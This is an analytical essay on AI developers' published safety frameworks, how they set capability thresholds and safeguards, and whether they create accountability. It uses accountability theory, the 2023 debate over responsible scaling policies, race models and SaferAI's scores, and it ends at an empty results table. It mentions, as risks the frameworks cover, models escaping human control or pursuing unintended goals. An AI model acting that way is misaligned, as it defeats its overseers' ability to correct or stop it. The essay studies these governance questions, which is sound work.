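# Public safety frameworks of AI developers and their effect on accountability

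## What AI safety frameworks are and what accountability requires

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company sets out how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. These companies are frontier developers, which work at or near the highest level of AI capability yet reached. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Each company writes its own framework, publishes it on its website and revises it by its own procedure. The practice began voluntarily, but laws in California and the European Union now refer to such documents.

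Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that draws on more than a hundred experts. The worry about autonomy is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. More familiar harms, such as fake intimate images and unlawful surveillance, get less attention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

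### If a model can do X, the company will do Y

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. In a simple example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of the kinds just listed, the developer will tighten its security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time. The condition is called a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company sets in advance, and the measures that lower the risk are called safeguards.

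Conditional commitments are attractive because people can make them without agreeing on how dangerous future models will be. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever help with a weapon can make the commitment expecting never to have to act on it, while someone who expects such a model next year gets a plan for dealing with it.

Much depends on how a company words the conditions that trigger its safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It reaches Critical when it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, reproduces OpenAI's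 wording for biology and chemistry. High there means that the model gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Without that fixed date, a company could compare each new model with the previous one, find only a small improvement each time, and never reach the threshold.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that reaching it called for stronger safeguards.

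### Tests, safeguards and decisions

The company has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold. Biologists may write questions for the model to answer. In an uplift trial, novices attempt a task with the model's help, and the testers compare them with people who don't have that help. A careless test underrates the model, so seven of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed include a commitment to draw out its full abilities. The results can be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and that these developers applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

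Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions. Other safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, through filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who has access, and bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report ways around the filters. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards on use, and eleven describe security for the weights. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. It recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure.

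METR found capability thresholds in only nine of twelve frameworks, although the *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents thresholds as a feature of every framework. The three exceptions are Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, which sort their systems by level of risk. NVIDIA gives a model a score from 1 to 5 based on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. The score is a kind of threshold, but an outsider cannot tell from it which capability would trigger which response.

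The frameworks leave a lot of the decision-making to executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, determine whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

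OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and proposed safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The leadership can overrule the group. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade the companies, recommends that OpenAI abolish that power. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company carries out its framework, but the institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

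### From one company to twelve

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Days later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations had signed up to an international text on the practice, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the four that joined later: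 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA.

The signatories promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples. Each must also describe what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the companies undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

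The wording is strong, but each company sets its own threshold. The text calls for input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". It also states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which matters a great deal for anyone who wants to check.

The passage on accountability deals mostly with internal measures. Companies commit to developing internal governance, assigning roles and providing resources. They will report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge whether they follow their frameworks. They may change their approach if they publish their reasons. The text sets no penalty for breaking a commitment.

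By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025; some of the others never did. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment by the organisation SaferAI, also covers twelve. The risks in the table are those METR listed in December 2025.

| Developer | Framework | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
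| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological threats |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
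| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyber operations; automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattack; CBRN weapons; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattack; automated AI research; self-replication; biological weapons |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse |
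| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats; cyberattack |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use; harmful outputs in ordinary use |

Developers have continued to revise their frameworks since then. Anthropic released version 3.4 of its policy in July 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices match legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its own approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. In August, it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

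### System cards and risk reports

A framework contains rules for models in general, including models that do not exist yet. The same companies also publish system cards, or model cards. A system card accompanies a particular model and gives the results of its pre-release tests, along with basic facts about how the company trained the model and what its limits are.

A risk report is an argument about the company's position as a whole. Anthropic's current policy requires it to issue one every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. Each report covers all of its publicly released models, as well as certain models that only its staff use, if they pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must present its evidence, state how much risk remains after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also review its previous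 report and describe where its practice has since departed from it.

A reader would look to the system card and the risk report for evidence that a company kept the commitments in its framework. These documents may not show everything. For example, Anthropic may redact parts of a public risk report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or because the information could help someone do harm. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason.

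### What accountability requires

Companies and governments use the word "accountability" freely about these documents. The legal and political scholar Mark Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrow definition. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

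Under this definition, transparency alone is not accountability, because a company can publish many pages without anyone in particular examining them. Consultation doesn't qualify either, because it happens before a decision, and accountability concerns what someone has already done. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if none are imposed, because without that possibility the actor is only supplying information.

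However, he defines consequences broadly, including fines, forced resignations, vetoes and damaging publicity. The body that passes judgement need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister. Even the duty to explain can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. A voluntary safety framework could therefore be part of a real accountability relationship, even if no law backs it.

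Bovens does not list a standard fixed in advance. A parliament questioning a minister already has laws, budgets and customs to judge by. In 2023 there were few such standards for severe risks from AI, and without them a company can always describe whatever it did as responsible. Other scholars do include one. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves "formulating and applying normative standards for assessing conduct". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) makes the practical case that if a company names its testers before training and states what support they will get, outsiders can check at release whether it followed through.

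The test for accountability therefore has four parts: a standard the company stated in advance, an account of what it did, someone able to check and judge that account, and consequences if the company fell short.

### The test on one commitment

The first row of the main table in Anthropic's current policy, for example, sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of existing protections, including filters at least as robust as its first generation of "Constitutional Classifiers", the automated systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

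Anthropic's policy sets a standard, and part of it is fairly firm. The phrase "at least as robust as" an earlier system gives a reviewer something to measure against, provided that somebody can still run that system. "Significantly help" is less precise, and Anthropic decides when it applies. The policy also recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that using or stealing their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but says it cannot guarantee doing so against attackers who keep adapting.

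*Account.* This is the strongest part. The risk reports must contain the test results, the safeguards in force and any noteworthy changes to them.

Anthropic will show the complete risk report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Outsiders have less information. Anthropic has committed to a full external review only when a risk report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Crossing the weapons threshold alone does not trigger a review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at any time. About once a year, an outside party will also check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the filters work.

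If a staff member's report of a breach proves true, Anthropic will take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". If the breach also involves a material safety risk, it will notify the board and *may* tell the public. The company imposes all of these consequences on itself. It can also change the standard if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change and the board approves it, but it must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences.

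Any heavier consequence would have to come from outside the company, from customers, journalists, investors, or regulators where a law applies. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between companies. Do the frameworks, as companies have written and used them, make them answerable to anyone but themselves? When companies compete over whose framework is better and outside groups publish the scores, does the competition raise safety standards or draw attention away from safety?

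## Arguments and models: how publication and rivalry could help or harm

A company can drop private safety rules without anyone outside noticing, but if it publishes them, its customers, staff and critics can hold it to the text. In a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner discuss promises of this kind as costly signals, meaning that the sender suffers political, reputational or financial losses if it fails to follow through. They call using public commitments in this way "tying hands", and give unilateral statements of AI policy as one example.

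Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In his retrospective, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he bases much of the case for these frameworks on companies' wish to avoid embarrassment. He argues that if a company has said a model with certain abilities isn't safe without a certain protection, it will try hard to have that protection ready, because falling short of its own published standard would look bad. Karnofsky calls this a forcing function and thinks it can work even when the commitment isn't absolute.

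Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to work on them, each with its own priorities and opinion of what was dangerous. Staff had to fit the filters into production systems, deal with complaints about false alarms and decide which customers could have exemptions. All of them knew from the published goal that the leadership wanted this done. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made the filters as robust without something very like its policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He also has a personal stake, since he is married to Anthropic's president.

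Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped refine the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that openness about these policies creates "a focal point for debate and for pressure to improve". Karnofsky made a similar point about risk reports in 2026. He argued that Anthropic's rules don't force the company to write good ones, but readers can compare companies' reports, and a good report puts pressure on the other companies. He added that the amount of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI.

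Reputation disciplines a company only under certain conditions. *Conditional Recall* (2025), drawing on older work in economics, says that outsiders must be able to monitor the company accurately and the company must care about the long term. Both conditions are doubtful for AI developers, because outsiders mostly see what a company chooses to publish, and a company that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry may not care much about its reputation in five.

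Developers can also rewrite their frameworks after people have acted on them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, wrote *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) after Anthropic gave up several commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He asked how far the company had benefited from people who reacted to the old promises. If recruits joined and critics held back because of a pledge, the company has already benefited by the time it withdraws the pledge. Karnofsky replies to this kind of worry that people should judge each change on its merits, so that good rules are hard to drop for bad reasons but bad rules are still easy to fix. That needs a judge outside the company, because otherwise the people who want the change also decide whether their reasons were good.

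A promise that is harder to break isn't always better. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic itself thinks this gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. This conflict of interest arises because the same company runs the test and bears the consequences of the result.

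### The dispute of October 2023

When Anthropic's framework was less than a month old and still the only one, people who feared an AI catastrophe began to argue in public about whether such documents would help. They called the documents responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which was Anthropic's term; "scaling" means building ever larger models. Many of them saw the alternative as a pause, in which everyone would stop training more powerful models.

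Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made the most enthusiastic case for the frameworks. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, posted as evhub (2023), he argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and might as well press companies to write that condition into their frameworks. He also argued that companies and governments give up future value more readily than present value, so it is easier to get promises about models that don't exist yet. In his plan, governments would then turn the voluntary rules into law. He thought governments were very good at dealing with an industry in which 80 per cent of companies have accepted a standard and the other 20 per cent are going ahead without it.

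Christiano was more guarded. He thought a very good framework, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold but would still leave a lot of it. People could reasonably complain, he wrote, that a private company causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction was not "responsible". He did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, and would have had significant reservations about them if he had thought they made regulation harder.

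Karnofsky went further in *We're Not Ready* (2023), saying that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. He doubted that anyone could build a large coalition for that, but thought conditional promises to pause could attract a much broader one. He also expected good regulation to be hard to design, and liked the idea of somebody making a first attempt. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) returns to this idea and describes voluntary adoption as a way to prototype and test a possible basis for regulation.

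Karnofsky saw a danger that governments might treat frameworks as sufficient and do nothing more, but he thought it was small. He argued that politicians would treat the companies' rules as a minimum if there were strong political support for stricter ones, and that without such support, an industry standard that included conditional pauses would still be much better than nothing. This argument treats political support as fixed, but his opponents thought the frameworks themselves were reducing it.

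Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe made that charge most bluntly in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They said that while campaigning for a halt, they kept hearing that they were a minority even among people worried about AI. Their listeners had concluded from the frameworks that there was an acceptable way to continue. Leahy and Gabe accused Christiano's side of letting companies use the policies to "safety-wash scaling". A commenter under Christiano's post made the same complaint about law, arguing that companies make things worse when they lobby governments to adopt their own risk framework, because this "distracts from policy efforts to prevent the increasing harms" and creates a perception of safety.

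Leahy and Gabe were reporting their own conversations, which are evidence that some people used frameworks as an argument against a halt. It is much harder to know whether politicians would have ordered a halt, or anything close to it, if no company had published a framework.

Siméon Campos had spent several months studying the safety standards of dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he criticized Anthropic for calling certain dangers "unlikely" without giving a number. He argued that the word could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, so if one of these dangers occurred, nobody could tell whether the cause was bad management or bad luck. He contrasted this with American nuclear rules, which require reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years.

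Campos was angrier about what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a careful company might continue past its own limits if less careful rivals posed unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way of stopping them, provided it openly admitted doing this. Campos thought every company would qualify, since none of them regards itself as the bad guy. He expected the companies to push for a weak version of the frameworks in law, and policymakers to accept it, because weak and strong versions differed in details that nobody had quantified. He wanted each company to publish the rules it believed would be sufficient and promise to follow them if every other large developer did the same and enforcement was reliable. In a reply to Karnofsky, posted as simeon c, he added that the frameworks were a compromise with people more optimistic than Karnofsky.

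Hubinger answered that he too thought the existing frameworks insufficient, but that the dispute was over whether weak rules now would make stronger rules easier or harder to pass later. He thought easier, because there would be repeated opportunities to legislate as AI grew in economic importance. Campos thought there would be too little time to correct a bad law.

At the start of 2025 a commenter on Hubinger's post, who still found voluntary policies useful, saw no likely way for 80 per cent of companies to have reasonable ones if powerful AI came soon. A year later Karnofsky observed that much of the most promising legislation that had passed or come close to passing consisted of a requirement to have some such policy. He did not think any of these laws came close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. Hubinger was therefore right that lawmakers would build on the voluntary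 policies, and Campos had some reason to fear the resulting laws.

### Rivals as a help and as a threat

Rivalry entered this dispute mainly as an obstacle, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it can also be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a process he calls a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" then spread it to the rest of the industry.

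Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because it was known for some practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Amodei says all this works better for the leading company, which has more power to make others improve, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

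Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect exists and mostly likes it, but he wonders how sincere the candidates are. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic cares about, which may give rivals a false impression of how much recruits care about it. His larger objection is that Anthropic competes to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and its competitors feel pressure to do both. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's "top" safety standard woefully inadequate. On that view, the gains in safety don't justify the added competition to build superintelligence, especially as Amodei says the method works to some extent from second place.

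A related worry is that contests over who is safest are a distraction. The critics of 2023 could not have been writing about rankings of frameworks, since only one framework existed, but their argument extends to rankings. A reader who learns that one company scored highest may not ask whether that score was good enough.

The opposite process is a race to the bottom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual account. One company cuts safety testing to release sooner, the others feel pressure to match it, and all end up spending less on safety than they would like, with nobody much further ahead. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Armstrong and colleagues modelled this kind of race mathematically in 2016. In their model, which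 *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out, each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A lower level improves a team's chance of finishing first, and each team that cuts safety encourages the others to do the same.

A company that believes this may decide that unilateral restraint is useless or harmful. Anthropic gave that reason in 2026 for no longer implying that it would pause alone. In a policy passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026), it argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out an earlier passage expressing the same worry, that responsible actors might keep their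 commitments while irresponsible ones "rush forward with dangerous AI".

Karnofsky now doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a framework. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model in which two parties would both gain from restraint but each is tempted to cheat. He may be right about those companies, but any developer can say the same of its competitors, which was Campos's objection to the white knight clause.

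### A game with one safeguard

A small example illustrates when rivalry would help. Two similar companies each have a safeguard that slows them down, such as an extra month of testing before release. Each decides whether to keep its safeguard without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and measure what each outcome is worth to the company, excluding effects on everyone else.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
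|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A drops it** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its safeguard, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If B drops its safeguard, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. A therefore gains 1 by dropping its safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop their safeguards and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

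Now suppose customers and recruits reward every company that keeps the safeguard. Dropping it saves 1, so any reward above 1 makes both companies keep it. With a reward of 2, each company gets 5.

The outcome changes if the reward, again 2, goes only to a company that keeps the safeguard when its rival drops it. If B drops the safeguard, A keeps it, because keeping gives A 3 (1 plus the reward) and dropping gives 2. If B keeps the safeguard, A can't earn the reward and drops it, because keeping gives 3 and dropping gives 4. In a stable outcome, exactly one company keeps the safeguard, so rivalry produces a leader but no common standard. The leader gets 3 and its less careful rival gets 4, so each would prefer the other to lead. If they can't settle who leads, there is also an equilibrium in which each keeps the safeguard with a probability of one half, and both drop it a quarter of the time.

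In Amodei's story about recruits, the companies that candidates turn down also lose something. Suppose that a company without the safeguard loses recruits worth more than 1 whenever its rival has it. Dropping the safeguard alone is then worth less than 3, so once both companies have it, both will keep it. If being the only company with the safeguard also brings a gain of more than 1, one company will adopt it first and the other will follow. If the gain is less than 1, both keeping the safeguard and both dropping it are stable, and an industry that starts without it may stay without it. A race to the top therefore requires a large enough gain for one company to go first and a large enough loss for the other to follow.

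Both companies will keep the safeguard, whichever of them the public thinks more highly of, if the fine for dropping it multiplied by the chance of being fined is more than 1. If the regulator imposes a fine of 2 in 40 per cent of cases, a company that drops the safeguard pays 0.8 on average, which is too little to make it keep the safeguard. At 60 per cent the average rises to 1.2, which is enough.

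Rewards have the same weakness, because a company can claim to have a safeguard that it has quietly dropped. If every company that appears careful gets a reward of 2, a company does better by being honest only when outsiders expose false claims more than half the time. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a similar risk in a larger model, where a team that ignores safety precautions may be found out and get nothing for its product in that round.

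The game has only two companies, which are identical, and a safeguard that is either present or absent. It doesn't model accidents or public harm from them. Adding competitors might make things worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

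The original game also has the companies meet only once, whereas real companies release model after model. Suppose they play it repeatedly, and each keeps its safeguard until it sees that the other has dropped its own, then drops it for good. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, when it could have had 3 throughout. Cheating leaves it no better off if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. Repetition can therefore deter cheating as a fine would, but this depends on each company seeing what the other is doing. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheat gets 4 twice, and the threshold rises from half to about 71 per cent.

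### When a disaster would ruin both companies

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study repetition and poor observation together, with a danger that both companies share. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from a standstill to full speed. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, less steeply, with its rival's. The level of safety, which reflects safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed below the firms' maximum. Whenever the most capable model is ahead of this level, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and a wider gap never makes a disaster less likely.

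The firms' behaviour depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in one number, the effective hazard. Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and that g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and there is no equilibrium in which both hold back permanently. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the state of play is no longer an equilibrium, but holding back to the pace of safety can be. Between the two values, either can happen.

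In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two values are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off holding back together. But a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again. It therefore races from the start, although the gain is only about 1.5 per cent.

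Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is correct for that leader, but it would be wrong if the rival were also willing to slow down. In this middle range, the rival may be willing if it expects the leader to do the same. A public promise to match a competitor's restraint might help create that expectation, although the model doesn't include promises. Promises would do little when the firms see the danger as low. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how large the danger is, but Karnofsky expects real companies to spend a long time in what he calls a grey zone, unable to make a good case that the risk is low or a compelling case that it is high.

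In another version, each firm sees its rival's new model only when the rival deploys it. The longer the delay between building a model and deploying it, the bigger the lead a firm that cheats can build before its rival responds. In the middle range, with a cap on how high the hazard can rise, joint restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. This is a reason for companies to publish not only their intentions but also facts about the models they use internally, as Anthropic's risk reports partly do.

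The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the losses to society.

### Promises with a punishment attached

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) add promises to a model of the race. Two teams compete for a large prize. In each round, a team can pay to work safely and advance one step, or work unsafely at no cost and advance further, by one and a half steps in the main example. A team that took risks may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. The model follows 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well.

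Before a race, a player can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if the other player agrees. A player who agrees and then cheats can be slowed down as punishment, either by an outside institution or by the other player, who also loses a little speed by punishing. A player who refuses to commit can take risks freely, but many of the safe players will then take risks too.

With these speeds, when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, the players would do better as a group by working safely, but they drift towards working unsafely. In that range, commitments with punishment led to less unsafe work than punishment alone, especially where punishment was inefficient. However, inefficient punishment still allowed some players to keep signing commitments and breaking them. When the chance of disaster was below about 33 per cent, punishing all unsafe work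 discouraged risks that are beneficial in the model. Voluntary commitments avoided this because players who had promised nothing went unpunished.

In the paper's model, a one-in-three chance of disaster counts as low risk because only the team that took the risk loses anything. The catastrophes that safety frameworks cover would also hurt people outside the race, so the paper's warning about over-regulation does not carry over to them. Its findings about promises are more useful. The commitments that worked were mutual, and somebody could punish a player for breaking them. Today's frameworks are one-sided, and the consequences written into them are mostly for the company itself to impose. The promise that Campos suggested in 2023, to follow strict rules if every other large developer did, is much closer to what Han and colleagues modelled.

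Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs for at least five rounds. Unsafe moves took a player forward one and a half steps, compared with one for a safe move, and had a higher immediate payoff. But they raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

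The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the groups at 60 and 90 per cent. The opponent's previous move mattered more. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant only in some versions. Both findings come from exploratory analysis done after the original predictions had failed, and the participants were playing a simple game, so the results may not apply to AI companies.

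If companies behave at all like these players, their decisions depend partly on which facts about their rivals they can see. A developer that learns of a competitor's new safeguard may want to match it, as Amodei hopes, but it may also want to drop a safeguard if it learns that a competitor has done so.

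## What the documents promise: scores and rankings

A company that wants to match its rivals' safety commitments, or promise less, needs to know what those rivals have promised. So do customers and recruits who might favor the more careful companies. Few of them will read twelve policy documents that each use different terms, but several outside groups have done so and published the results as percentages, letter grades or checklists.

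### How a policy becomes a percentage

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has produced the most detailed assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. It uses 65 criteria, based on an earlier paper that adapts practices from nuclear power, aviation and banking to AI. The criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including those nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it is approaching that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the evidence that they work, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and what the public learns. Each group counts for a quarter of the total,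 but the criteria within a group carry different weights.

A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. It scores 0 if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 25 if the information is sparse, 50 if the approach is structured but has important gaps, and 100 if the treatment is exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

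One criterion is whether a company states its risk tolerance in words, meaning the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75 per cent because it describes the outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI scored 50 per cent because it gives a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but sets no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind, which wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, scored 10 per cent.

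One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable people might disagree about whether a score should be 25 or 50 per cent. For this reason, they publish a quotation and a reason for every score, so a company that considers its score unfair can point to the exact line it disputes.

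A company's score on a single criterion can matter when rankings are close. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) reproduces SaferAI's weights and its July 2025 scores for five companies. Decision-making made up a quarter of the governance group and was divided equally among four criteria, each worth one sixty-fourth of the total. On whether a company names an owner for every key risk, xAI got 75 per cent and Google DeepMind got 0. If Google DeepMind had matched xAI on this criterion, its total would have risen by about 1.2 points, which is more than the one point separating the top two companies in the full study.

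### The results

The last column of the table leaves out governance and averages the other three groups.

| Developer | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
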